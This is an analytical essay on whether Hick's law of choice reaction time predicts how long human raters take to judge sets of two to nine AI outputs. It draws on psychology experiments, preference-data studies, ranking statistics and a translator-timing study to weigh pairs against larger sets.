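Hick required participants to stay accurate. According to Usher and colleagues, participants did preliminary blocks of trials with each number of lamps and adjusted their speed until they stopped making errors. Hick then used the block that followed the first perfect one. The race model produces a logarithm because of this accuracy requirement. Without it, a person could keep the same threshold for every n, and the extra options would reduce accuracy instead of increasing response time.

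People often, but not always, hold accuracy steady without such a procedure. Earlier experiments disagreed about whether errors increase with the number of options, even when response times followed Hick's law. In the two experiments in *Context effects in multi-alternative decision making* (2012), error rates were mostly independent of the number of options, except when the context led participants to give up accuracy for speed. In a follow-up, *An optimal adjustment procedure to minimize experiment time*, the same researchers proposed that participants try to finish the whole experiment as fast as they can without making too many errors.

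That could also describe a paid rater. Someone who earns a fixed amount per task has a reason to spend no longer on eight outputs than on four. In Baker and colleagues' framework, this rater loses a lot by taking more time and little by making errors. Hick's participants also knew when they had pressed the wrong key, whereas raters rarely find out which of their judgments were wrong. Usher and colleagues suggest that people without feedback may go by how confident they feel. For raters, this would keep accuracy constant only if they were equally accurate whenever they felt equally confident, whether they were judging two outputs or eight.

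A study that measures only how long raters take can't show whether this account applies to them. If raters take no longer as outputs are added, they may have found the larger sets no harder, or they may have accepted more errors.

### Reading one text at a time

All the accumulators in the race run at the same time, and adding an option adds another stream of evidence without slowing the others. This is plausible for lamps, which a person can take in at a glance. Models of choice by value often share the assumption. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making*, for example, describes optimal stopping rules for people who receive "simultaneous evidence streams" on the values of two or three options. But Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch point out in *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* that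 in real decisions people move their eyes from item to item and tend to choose what they have looked at longer.

In the race, evidence from all the outputs arrives in parallel, but a rater can't read eight texts at once. If evidence comes from only one output at a time, the rater has to examine each in turn. Keeping accuracy at 76 percent would then take about 6 times as long for four outputs as for two, and about 19 times as long for eight, compared with 3 and nearly 5 times as long in the parallel case. A rater could save time by dropping weak outputs early, but the time needed would still grow far faster than a logarithm.

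Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021), in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, studied people who had to look at options one by one. They showed 49 participants pictures of 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks, asked them to choose one to eat, and tracked their eyes through 200 such choices. Afterward the participants rated how much they liked each snack, as a measure of its value.

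Response time rose by about 85 milliseconds per added snack, or 2.3 seconds between 9 and 36 snacks. At Hick's 200 milliseconds per bit, it would have risen by 0.4 seconds. The 85-millisecond figure comes from fitting a straight line, so it doesn't show that the growth was linear, but the increase was too large for people to have taken in the whole screen at a glance.

Participants also didn't look at every snack, and the share they looked at fell by about 1.5 percentage points with each snack added to the set. Among the snacks they had seen, they chose one with the highest rating 84 percent of the time, whatever the size of the set. The race model requires this constant accuracy, but the figure leaves out the snacks they never looked at, and they might have liked one of those best.

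Thomas and colleagues then compared several explanations. If people simply took the first snack that was good enough, they would nearly always choose the last one they looked at, but they did so in only 45 percent of trials. A model in which people become more likely to stop as time passes and as they find better snacks fitted the choices and times slightly better than accumulation did. Accumulation better explained why people chose the snacks they had looked at longest. In the version of accumulation that worked best, support for each snack depends on how it compares with the others, and builds up faster while a person is looking at it.

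The snacks were also easier to choose among than texts because there were only 80 of them, each appeared about 50 times, and participants could learn to search for a favorite. Raters can't know which text they are looking for, and reading another text takes much longer than glancing at a snack. If they skip some outputs to save time, they may miss the best one, however carefully they compare the rest.

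## The view that the law covers only trained responses to known signals

The fixed-rate and noisy-evidence views explain Hick's law differently, but both apply it to choosing in general. After reviewing the experiments, Liu and colleagues restated it as a law about simple tasks, in which the slope shrinks as the response suits the signal better and as people practice more. With a well-suited response and enough practice, extra options add almost no time.

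People in Hick's experiment had to remember which key went with which lamp, but a rater has no such rule to learn. The hard part for a rater is deciding which response is best, and clicking the button beside it is then trivial. If reaction times in Hick's experiment rose with the number of lamps mainly because matching a lamp to its key took longer, the law has little bearing on raters.

### When the response suits the signal

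In 1959, Leonard had people rest their fingers on vibrators and press whichever one vibrated. Reaction time was almost the same however many fingers the task involved. Mowbray got the same result when people read numerals aloud. Hick, by contrast, arranged his lamps in an irregular circle, so participants had to learn which finger belonged to each lamp. Psychologists say these tasks differ in stimulus–response compatibility, which is how naturally a response matches its signal.

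A pilot experiment in *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* shows that compatibility affects the slope even when the equipment stays the same. Six young adults reached for one of several buttons when a light came on. The slope was 31 milliseconds per bit when they reached for the lit button and 68 milliseconds per bit when they had to reach for the one opposite it.

The pattern also appears across laboratories. Teichner and Krebs (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance IV*, pooled 59 studies in which people responded to lamps or digits by pressing keys or speaking. With little practice, the time people took to name a digit aloud didn't depend on how many digits were possible. In the other three combinations of signal and response, it rose with the logarithm of the number of options. Naming digits wasn't particularly fast, since with four or fewer options people were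 quicker to press a key in response to a lamp.

Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name codes*, confirmed that naming times stay flat as the number of possible digits rises to eight, although people were faster when they knew in advance which digit was coming. In *Effects of directional uncertainty on visually-guided joystick pointing* (2005), people pointing with a joystick also reacted faster to a single known target than to one of several, but increasing the possible targets from two to eight slowed them only slightly.

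Eye movements are the clearest exception. Kveraga, Boucher and Hughes (2002), in *Saccades operate in violation of Hick's Law*, found that the number of places where a target might appear had no effect on how soon people looked at it. When people had to look away from the target instead, or press a key assigned to its location, their response times followed Hick's law again. *The oculomotor signature of expected surprise* reviews evidence that the law also seems to hold when a cue tells people which of several targets to look at. Eye movements therefore depart from the law when the person only has to look at whatever has just appeared, which takes no rule.

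### What practice does to the slope

Practice can flatten the line even when the response doesn't suit the signal. In a study by Knight and Dagnall, the slope fell from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit in two months. Mowbray reported that after six months of practice at a key-pressing task, people chose among up to ten options as fast as between two. Seibel compared sets of 31 and 1,023 signals (about 5 and 10 bits) after more than 75,000 trials. At Hick's 200 milliseconds per bit, reactions to the larger set should have taken a second longer, but reaction times were almost the same.

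Teichner and Krebs estimated how fast this happens. For people who press a key in response to a digit, their equations imply a slope, in seconds per bit, of

b = 0.425 − 0.07 log₁₀ N

where N is the number of practice trials. The slope is 285 milliseconds after 100 trials and 145 after 10,000, and reaches zero after about 1.2 million.

For lamps and keys, the slope starts lower and falls more slowly. Teichner and Krebs's fit gives 124 milliseconds per bit after Hick's 8,000 trials, and the resulting line is within 0.03 seconds of each of Hick's times, which they had not used in the fit. Part of the gap between 124 and the usual figure of 200 arises because Hick used log₂(n + 1), which gives a steeper slope for the same times. The arguments below use 200, which is more favorable to the law.

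It is less certain that practice can remove the slope altogether. The psychologist Alan Welford objected that most of these studies hadn't controlled how often people responded to each signal. A thousand trials give a person 500 attempts at each of two lamps but only 100 at each of ten. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* raises the possibility that such differences explain part of Hick's law, because each signal in a large set is rarer and has usually come up less recently. It also notes that Hale still found that the number of options had a sizeable effect after 5,000 trials, and Hyman found the same after 15,000.

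Compatibility also seems to be more than practice acquired before the experiment. If numeral naming were flat only because adults have done it for decades, young children should show a slope. Morin and Forrin tested first and third graders in 1965 and found almost no slope in either group, though the results varied a lot.

In any case, raters can't practice in this way, because the flattening depends on seeing the same few signals thousands of times and a rater sees each text once. Experience may make raters faster at applying the guidelines or spotting a familiar kind of mistake, but those skills are different from a trained response to a known signal.

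### The final click

Liu and colleagues point out that most computer interfaces are highly compatible, because a user responds to item 4 lighting up by clicking on item 4, not item 10. To see how much Hick's law still applies in such interfaces, they reanalyzed two experiments in which people selected a highlighted command. Reaction time rose by 32 milliseconds per bit when people touched a tablet with one predetermined finger, by 8 when they used one of several fingers, and by 4 when they used a mouse.

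Timing in these experiments stopped when the finger or pointer first moved. People can start moving before they have decided where to go, so the figures may leave out part of the decision. They are still a reasonable guide to a rater's last step, clicking on the output they have already chosen. With eight outputs on the screen, the law would add between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds to that click.

### Other ways for time to grow

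Raters' times might follow a logarithmic curve, but Liu and colleagues argue that such a curve wouldn't show that Hick's law was at work, because any strategy that repeatedly halves the possibilities produces one. People who look for a word in an alphabetical menu can discard half of it at each step, so a menu of 32 words takes five steps and one of 64 takes six. The time grows logarithmically because the list is in order, not because of reaction time.

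Hick considered halving as a mechanism for the lamps in one of the models in his 1952 paper. In that model, the person runs through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features of a signal, and each test eliminates half of the remaining candidates. Laming later criticized this kind of account severely. Even if it were correct for lamps, finding the same curve in another task wouldn't show that people were using the same mechanism there.

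Raters could use halving to add an output to a set they have already ranked. With seven ranked outputs, the rater compares the new one with the fourth, then with the second or sixth, and then with one more. That makes three comparisons, and a set of fifteen would need four. The time to place a new output would grow with the logarithm of the number already ranked, even if each comparison took a minute of careful reading.

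A rater can't halve a set of n outputs that nobody has ordered yet. If they inspect the outputs one at a time, the time they need grows in proportion to n. If they compare every output with every other, it grows with the number of pairs, n(n−1)/2.

| Outputs | Bits, log₂ n | Outputs to inspect | Pairs to compare |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 9 | 36 |

Going from two outputs to nine therefore multiplies the work by 3.2, 4.5 or 36, depending on what the rater does. Most raters probably both read and compare. Suppose, for illustration, that reading an output takes 20 seconds and comparing two already read takes 5. A rater who compares every pair would need 45 seconds for two outputs, 110 for four and 360 for nine. With nine outputs, comparisons take up half of the time.

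That rater is doing more than the task requires. A rater can pick the best output by remembering the best so far and comparing each new one with it, which takes n − 1 comparisons. The totals are then 45, 95 and 220 seconds, which grow linearly with n. A full ranking doesn't require comparing every pair either. Someone who places each output in the ranking by repeatedly halving the range of possible positions needs at most 5 comparisons for four outputs and 21 for nine. Growth as steep as n(n−1)/2 would suggest that raters weren't relying on their earlier comparisons, perhaps because they had forgotten them or didn't trust them.

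Liu and colleagues expect selection times in practical tasks to grow faster than logarithmically, because any real task is likely to involve more work than Hick's task did. For raters, the time spent reading is enough to make this likely, unless they skip or skim some of the texts.

### How much time is at stake

The simplest argument for ignoring Hick's law is that the time it describes is tiny. At 200 milliseconds per bit, choosing among eight options (3 bits) takes 0.6 seconds. Reading eight responses of 150 words each would take 400 seconds at the speed de Langis and colleagues measured, about a third of a second per word, so the choice would add 0.15 percent.

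Ranking doesn't change this much. Putting nine outputs in order requires 18.5 bits, the most of any rating task compared earlier, but at the rate for lamps that would take only 3.7 seconds.

Going from two options to eight adds 2 bits, or 0.4 seconds, and an effect that small would also be very hard to detect. If judgment times had a standard deviation of 30 seconds, an experimenter would need about 88,000 judgments with each number of options to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Even if Hick's law were exactly true of the moment of choice, a developer planning a rating task could leave it out of the budget.

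This argument works against applying the 200 milliseconds measured with lamps to raters, but not against the view that the slope depends on how hard the options are to tell apart.

### The reply from noisy evidence

In the race model of Usher and colleagues, the slope depends on the strength of the evidence, and keys have no special role. Evidence five times as strong would cut a slope of 200 milliseconds per bit to 8 milliseconds. Evidence a tenth as strong would raise the same slope to 20 seconds per bit, so going from two options to eight would add 40 seconds.

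On this account, the lines are flat because the signals are so clear that people need hardly any time to separate them from noise. For example, a person who feels a fingertip buzz has little doubt about which finger to press. Caballero and colleagues, whose model also derives Hick's law from noisy evidence, accept that the effect of n becomes undetectable when the link between signal and response is very simple or very well learned.

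Weaker signals bring the slope back in Leonard's task, as they should if strong signals are the reason for the flat lines. Kveraga and Hughes (2005), in *Effects of stimulus-response uncertainty on saccades to near-threshold targets*, cite a 1982 study by ten Hoopen and colleagues in which the vibrations were weak and low in frequency, and the number of possible fingers had a robust effect on reaction time. People were still pressing the key that vibrated, so the signal must be clear, as well as compatible with the response, for reaction time to stay flat as options are added.

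But noise in the signal can't explain everything. In the pilot experiment with the buttons, the light was just as visible when people had to reach for the opposite button, but the slope more than doubled. Looking away from a target shows the same thing, since the target is no harder to see. A defender of the race model would have to say that applying an awkward rule is also a noisy process, in which support for the right response builds up slowly. That is plausible, but it adds a second source of noise to the model, and the explanation can't be tested until an experimenter measures that noise separately.

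Both sides could therefore be right about the experiments with lamps, but their views lead to different expectations about how long raters take to decide after reading the texts. If Hick's slope comes only from matching responses to signals, there is no reason to expect this decision time to follow the law. If the slope comes from noise, decision time could follow the law, with the steepest slope when the outputs are close in quality. An experimenter could test this by keeping the number and length of the texts fixed and varying only how much better the best one is.

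*The time course of perceptual choice* (Usher and McClelland, 2001) had already applied accumulators beyond simple reactions. Its model accounted for both Hick's law and how context helps people identify printed words. However, identifying a word still means recognizing something familiar, and there is a correct answer.

### Choosing a favorite without training

Choosing a favorite from a set of unfamiliar things is a closer parallel to rating. *A Context-Sensitive Alternative to Hick's Law of Choice Reaction Times* (Vigo, Doan and colleagues, 2023) analyzed experiments in which people saw between 2 and 12 clocks, shoes or T-shirts and picked the one they liked most. Nobody had taught them which response went with which picture. Across 56 kinds of sets, the logarithm of the number of items still accounted for 76 percent of the variance in average choice times.

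That result counts against the view that the law covers only trained responses, but less strongly than it seems to. Of the 56 kinds of sets, 44 had either four or twelve items, so the logarithmic fit depends largely on the difference between those two sizes, and a straight line might fit about as well. A separate group of participants saw the twelve-item sets, which also makes the comparison less reliable. The experiments show that larger sets took people longer, but not that the time grew logarithmically.

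Vigo and colleagues' main finding is that the number of items isn't enough to predict how long people take to choose. The items varied in a few features with two values each, such as shape, size and color. Three such features make eight possible items, and there are six structurally different ways to pick four of them. In one, all four items have a feature in common, such as the same color. In another, any two items differ in exactly two features. People chose more slowly from the first kind of set, although it is easier to learn as a category. Vigo and colleagues suggest this is because items in an orderly set are easier to confuse with one another.

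Their alternative to Hick's law adds a term for this orderliness. Choice time is proportional to

ln n + kΦ²

where Φ measures how orderly the set is and k how sensitive people are to order. When Φ is zero, only the logarithm is left. For the six kinds of four-item sets built from three features, differences in structure accounted for 97 percent of the variance in average times. That is a fit to only six averages, and the figure fell to 68 percent across all 25 kinds of four-item sets. The number of items explains nothing in these comparisons because it never changes. Over the full range from 2 to 12 items, adding structure to size raised the explained variance from 76 to 87 percent, so size remained the better predictor of the two.

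If the same holds for texts, a rater would take longer to choose among eight responses that share an opening, a layout and most of their points than among eight that take different approaches. Responses sampled from one AI model often resemble each other in this way. The effect on judging time could be much larger for texts than for shirts, because people can see a shirt's color at a glance but have to read two similar responses closely to find where they differ.

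## The view that raters should see more outputs at once

Hick's law describes how extra options slow a decision, but developers who show raters four or nine outputs usually justify the extra outputs by their benefits. A larger set may be worth showing even if raters take longer and make more mistakes, as long as it yields more usable data per hour of work.

### From four outputs to two to nine

In the best-known early experiment in training AI from human preferences, Christiano and colleagues (2017) asked raters to compare pairs of short video clips of simulated robots. With text, a rater also has to understand the prompt before judging any response to it. To spread that effort over more responses, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked raters to pick the best of four. Some raters chose among short continuations of a passage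 from a book, and others among summaries of a news article or a Reddit post. In early trials the researchers had asked people to score outputs with a number, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently.

A year later, much of the same OpenAI team went back to pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons of two summaries. Raters first wrote what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the original post, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. To get better data, the team began keeping in close contact with raters and collecting judgments in large batches. Neither change concerned how many summaries raters compared at once, so the return to pairs isn't evidence that four had been too many.

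Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses at once. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons, so their 33,000 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, 3 to 18 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had.

Datasets published since 2025 vary in how many outputs raters see at once. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 choices of the best of four. For *IndoPref* (2025), a collection of preferences in Indonesian, people rated five responses for relevance and fluency and then picked an overall favorite. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses pairs. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also saw pairs and placed each one on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators saw an AI answer beside a real user's answer and said which looked more human and which they would rather endorse. None of these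 datasets required raters to give a full ranking. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, call the choice between two the most popular form of human feedback.

Zhang and colleagues give a reason for larger sets that is unrelated to speed. Raters can express a preference only for responses they are shown. If someone wants a religious answer to a question about grief and every response is secular, their choice won't reveal that wish. But showing more responses adds variety slowly, because a model's responses tend to be similar. When the researchers sampled four responses independently from a model, only 15 percent of sets included one that reflected traditional values. When they asked the model to write four responses with diverse values, 60 percent did. If each independent response has the same chance of being traditional, a set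 would need about 23 of them to reach 60 percent, which is more than a rater could be expected to read.

### Why 36 pairs are worth less than 36 comparisons

Many of the comparisons in a ranking follow from others, and one mistake by the rater can affect several of them. A rater who misreads one of nine responses and ranks it last instead of first gets eight comparisons wrong, whereas the same mistake in a separate pair would make only one wrong.

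Ouyang and colleagues found that this overlap caused a problem in training. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples instead of general preferences. Each response from a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so one pass could train the reward model on the same text eight times. They solved the problem by processing all the comparisons from a ranking together and averaging them. This also took less computation, because the reward model scored each of the nine responses once instead of processing 36 pairs. Each prompt then counted equally in training, whether its ranking implied 6 comparisons or 36.

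Another solution is not to split the ranking at all. The Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. If output i has score rᵢ, the chance that the rater picks it from a set is

P(i is best) = e^(rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ)

where the sum covers every output still in the set. The probability of a whole ranking is the product of these chances. For three outputs with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the rater puts the first on top with probability 0.67 and then prefers the second to the third with probability 0.73, so the ranking in order of score has a probability of 0.49. With two outputs, the formula reduces to the one that reward models use for pairs. Ziegler and colleagues trained on the first step alone, because their raters named only a winner.

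Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared learning from whole rankings with the method Ouyang and colleagues used, which splits each ranking into pairs. They assumed that people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model and that the true score is a weighted sum of known features of the output. They proved that the estimated scores approach the true ones with both methods. With enough data, the whole-ranking method has the smaller error. In simulations with up to 500 rankings, its advantage was larger for sets of nine than for sets of four.

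However, splitting doesn't lose much. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) had already shown in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* that methods based on splitting can come within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible error when people rank randomly assigned sets. For outputs of equal quality, the Plackett–Luce formula gives the exact loss, which is about 6 percent of the information for rankings of four and 12 percent for rankings of nine.

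What the rater does with the set makes a bigger difference. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) asks how many judgments it takes to find an item close to the best of N. If people name only the winner of each set, the number needed grows as

(N/ε²) ln(1/δ)

where ε is how far the chosen item may fall short of the best and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The size of the set doesn't appear in the formula, so apart from a constant factor, naming the best of nine is no more useful than naming the better of two. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reports the same result for putting all N items in order. It also shows that people who rank the top m items in each set, instead of naming only a winner, need about m times fewer judgments.

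### What these proofs take for granted

All of these results assume that raters follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which the odds between two outputs stay the same whatever else is on the screen. Raters can still make more mistakes in larger sets under this model. An output that beats each of its rivals 76 percent of the time is favored over each by about 3.2 to 1, so it would win 51 percent of choices among four and 31 percent among eight. But the model doesn't account for a rater who tires, forgets the third response while reading the seventh, or starts to skim. Those are the usual worries about large sets, so we can't tell from the proofs whether they are justified.

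Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small sets because people have limited memory and processing capacity. They cite Miller's 1956 article, which mostly concerned a different kind of judgment, and a later recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options. OpenAI's rankings of nine outputs exceeded that limit.

Near-copies cause another problem. Suppose raters are evenly divided between a cautious answer and a bold one. If the developer adds a second cautious answer almost identical to the first, the model predicts that raters will choose each of the three a third of the time. But the people who liked the bold answer would probably still choose it, and the two cautious answers would share the other half. A reward model trained on choices from such sets may therefore underrate answers that have near-copies.

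### How much a rater can say per output read

Reading takes up most of a rater's time, so a fair comparison between set sizes should measure the information gained per output read, not per judgment. Suppose a rater never makes mistakes, every answer is equally likely beforehand, and every output takes the same time to read. Picking the best of n outputs then gives log₂(n)/n bits per output, and ranking all of them gives log₂(n!)/n. The following figures are calculated from these formulas, not measured in an experiment.

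| Outputs | Pick the best, bits per output | Full ranking, bits per output |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.91 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 2.05 |

When raters pick only the best output, choosing from three gives slightly more information per output than choosing from two, and choosing from four gives no more than choosing from two. Beyond four, the information per output falls, because each extra output takes just as long to read but adds less information to the choice. When raters rank all the outputs, the information per output keeps rising as outputs are added, and ranking nine gives about four times as much per output as ranking two.

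Real raters are less consistent than this. Fisher information measures how precisely a judgment helps to determine the outputs' scores. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a choice among s outputs of exactly equal quality contributes 1 − 1/s. This is 1/2 for a pair and 3/4 for four outputs, and it is always below 1. Picking a winner from even a huge set therefore gives less information than two pairwise comparisons, which is why the set size disappears from the formula above.

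The total for a full ranking is the sum of the contributions of its successive choices. For four outputs, these are 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which add up to 1.92, equivalent to 3.8 separate pairs. The next table shows the same calculation for other judgments.

| Outputs read | Used as separate pairs | Pick the best | Full ranking |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 12.3 |

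A ranking of nine outputs is thus equivalent to about 12 independent comparisons, not 36. That is still more than the four or five comparisons a rater would make by reading nine outputs in pairs. With the illustrative times used earlier, 20 seconds to read an output and 5 to compare two, 12.3 separate pairs would take about 555 seconds. Ranking nine outputs would take 360, even if the rater compared every output with every other. A developer who wants larger sets should therefore ask for rankings, as long as raters can rank nine outputs about as reliably as they compare two.

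Picking the best of four outputs looks less efficient than comparing pairs, since reading four outputs would provide two pairs and the choice is worth only one and a half. But the rater also has to read the prompt, and a long prompt can make the set of four more efficient. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of an article of up to 1,000 words with a 100-word summary. A rater would read 1,400 words to choose among four such summaries, compared with 1,800 for one and a half pairs about different articles. Chatbot prompts are shorter than the answers. The prompts that de Langis and colleagues used averaged 84 words and the responses about 136. Choosing among four of those responses means reading 628 words, compared with 534 for one and a half pairs. The argument for sharing the prompt is therefore strong for summaries but weak for ordinary chatbot answers. A developer can also save some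 of this reading by giving the rater two pairs in a row about the same prompt.

### An experiment with groups of robot clips

The formulas can't show whether people produce more with larger sets. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with video clips of simulated robots. The program sorts the clips by similarity and displays them as segments of a circular chart. The user selects two groups of clips, moves any that don't fit, and says which group is closer to the desired behavior. The user therefore makes a pairwise comparison between groups rather than ranking the clips.

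Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses the reward model, tried this program and an ordinary one that showed two clips at a time. They spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each, in seven rounds of three minutes. The clips showed a one-legged hopping robot, and partly trained versions of it produced new clips between rounds. Participants had to prefer clips in which the robot moved farther to the right, with height as a tiebreaker.

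Participants produced 86.7 percent more preferences in the same time with groups than with pairs, and nine of the ten produced more. The researchers checked each preference against the hopper's true reward and found that 10.8 percent were wrong with groups, compared with 12.8 percent with pairs. Robots trained on the group preferences also scored higher on average (1,043 against 648) and did better in seven of ten cases, but there were too few participants for the researchers to claim statistical significance.

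When a person compares two groups of clips, the program records as many preferences as there are clips in the larger group, so preferring one group of five to another counts five times. The gain of 86.7 percent therefore doesn't mean that people made 86.7 percent more judgments. The researchers first tried counting all 25 possible pairs, but the robots often got stuck on mediocre behavior, which is further evidence that the pairs implied by a single judgment are worth less than separate judgments.

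Kompatscher and colleagues suggest that the error rate was lower because averaging over similar clips makes a misjudged clip less likely to decide the outcome. But participants also chose some of the comparisons themselves, so they may have chosen easier ones.

Simulated users, which the researchers programmed to make noisy judgments in six tasks, help to separate these effects. Each method had five training runs per task. Users who compared groups selected by the program gave about three times as many preferences as users who compared pairs. The robots' final scores were also 41 percent higher with groups, but the difference in scores wasn't significant. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of preferences, groups did significantly worse than pairs. Simulated users who also picked their own comparisons did best in both tests, and the 69 percent improvement in the paper's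 abstract comes from them, not from the ten experts. Grouping seems to help by producing more preferences, although each one is less informative than a preference from a separate pair.

Even if the results hold up, they may not apply to text. A person can watch several clips of a hopping robot at once and see which group travels farther, but can't read several answers at once. The program can also group clips by comparing the movements of the robot's joints, and a rater can easily see when a clip doesn't belong. A false sentence in one of five similar answers is harder to spot, so a rater who judged the group from a sample could miss it. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that their design would scale to the range of things a language model can write.

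### The case for pairs, and what long runs of them do to people

The participants in that experiment found groups more useful and efficient but pairs easier. One who got excellent results with groups still described pairs as "quick" and "less cognitively demanding". Another preferred pairs because there were only three possible answers. Participants had half an hour of training, and some still needed several rounds to get used to groups. Pairs need almost no explanation, which is an advantage for a developer who hires many raters for short periods.

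Developers can also get more out of pairs without adding outputs, for example by choosing the pairs better. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 items with hidden true values and compared random pairing with a system modeled on Swiss chess tournaments. After each round, the system pairs items whose result is hard to predict, as measured by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one item beats the other. This value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item has a 90 percent chance of winning. The Swiss-style system estimated the true values better than random pairing did for most budgets up to about 16,000 comparisons.

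The method's weakness is that evenly matched items are also the hardest for people to judge, and simulated raters don't get tired of hard decisions. The developer also has to wait for each round's results before preparing the next. The method needs a pool of items that raters can compare with one another repeatedly, whereas a typical preference dataset has thousands of prompts with a few responses each.

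Another way to get more information from raters is to ask how much better the winner is. If every point on a nine-point scale were equally likely, an error-free answer would carry 3.2 bits, or 1.6 per output, which is more per output than a full ranking of four provides. Raters can't use all nine points that reliably, but Stiennon and colleagues found that even comparisons raters were less confident about improved the reward model, though less than confident ones did.

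Judging outputs in pairs does have its own drawback, because a developer needs many comparisons and the repetition is tiring. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave in a kitchen. A complete set of pairs required 153 comparisons of robot videos. To prevent extreme fatigue, the researchers stopped the task after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Participants found the task much more burdensome than describing their preferences in their own words, which took about six minutes.

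Those participants had severe motor impairments, so each response may have taken them more effort than it would take most raters. They also spent half an hour on the pairs but only six minutes on the spoken description, and almost any repetitive task would be more tiring than talking given that difference in time. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to compare every possible pair, but it didn't include rankings or larger sets.

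Fatigue isn't specific to pairs either. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of one text at a time. Their runs of identical labels averaged about 1.4 to 1.5 labels at first and 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly for two of the three, in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. They may have begun to repeat labels without thinking, although batches with a less even mix of texts would also produce longer runs.

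Larger sets reduce repetition but make each task more demanding. A rater who reads 36 outputs makes 18 decisions if they come in pairs and only four rankings if they come in sets of nine, but each ranking requires keeping track of nine texts. To find out which is more tiring, an experimenter would have to give raters the same outputs in both formats and track their accuracy over a whole working day.

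## Does judging time grow with the logarithm of the number of outputs?

The earlier estimates of how much a rater can say per hour used made-up times of 20 seconds to read an output and 5 seconds to compare two. Zouhar and colleagues timed professional translators who judged one, two, three or four outputs together, and judging time didn't grow with the logarithm of the number of outputs. Going from one translation to two added 33 seconds, and from two to four added 126. With logarithmic growth, each doubling would have added the same amount.

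### One to four translations at a time

The translators worked on 38 English documents with 97 paragraphs of 10 to 120 words each. The documents included news articles, screenshots of social media posts and short narrated videos. Nine machine systems and one human had translated them into Japanese. The researchers added two duplicates to make 12 translations of each document, which divide evenly into screens of one, two, three or four.

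A translator who saw one version at a time went through 12 screens for each document, and one who saw four at a time went through three. Each translator used all four formats in random order but saw each document in only one format. On each screen, they read the source, marked the minor and major errors in every translation, and scored each translation from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5. The columns had the same width in every format so that the layout wouldn't affect the results.

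The paper gives the average time per translated paragraph. Multiplying that average by the number of translations on the screen gives the time for the whole set.

| Translations shown | Seconds per translation | Seconds for the set | Seconds added by the last one | Logarithmic curve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 77.8 | 78 | – | 78 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 111 | 33 | 111 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 161 | 50 | 130 |
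| 4 | 59.3 | 237 | 76 | 144 |

The last column extends the logarithmic curve that passes through the first two times. Judging four translations took 65 percent longer than that curve predicts, and also longer than the 177 seconds predicted by a straight line through the same two points.

A logarithmic curve fitted to all four totals still accounts for 86 percent of their variance, but a straight line accounts for 97 percent. Almost any rising curve comes fairly close to four rising points, which is a reason to be wary of studies that report a good logarithmic fit without trying another curve.

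The results are less tidy for each type of material. These are the seconds for the whole set, again multiplied out:

| Material | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News | 81 | 102 | 129 | 230 |
| Social media posts | 55 | 78 | 167 | 171 |
| Narrated videos | 100 | 174 | 214 | 341 |

News was the only material for which each added translation took more time than the one before. With social media posts, the third added 89 seconds and the fourth only 4, which looks like chance. With videos, the third added less than the second. It is therefore uncertain whether the added time rises steadily with every output. The case against a logarithm is stronger, because for all three materials, going from two translations to four added much more time than going from one to two (128 seconds against 21 for news, 92 against 23 for posts, and 167 against 74 for videos).

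The paper's confidence intervals don't help much in judging how much chance affects these numbers. The intervals for the overall times range from ±0.01 to ±0.05. If those are seconds, they are implausibly narrow for times that vary this much between materials.

### Why the second translation was cheap and the fourth wasn't

A translator has to understand the source text whether there is one translation to judge or four. If the source takes s seconds and each translation takes t, the first two totals give t = 33 and s = 45. The second translation adds only 33 seconds because the translator already understands the source.

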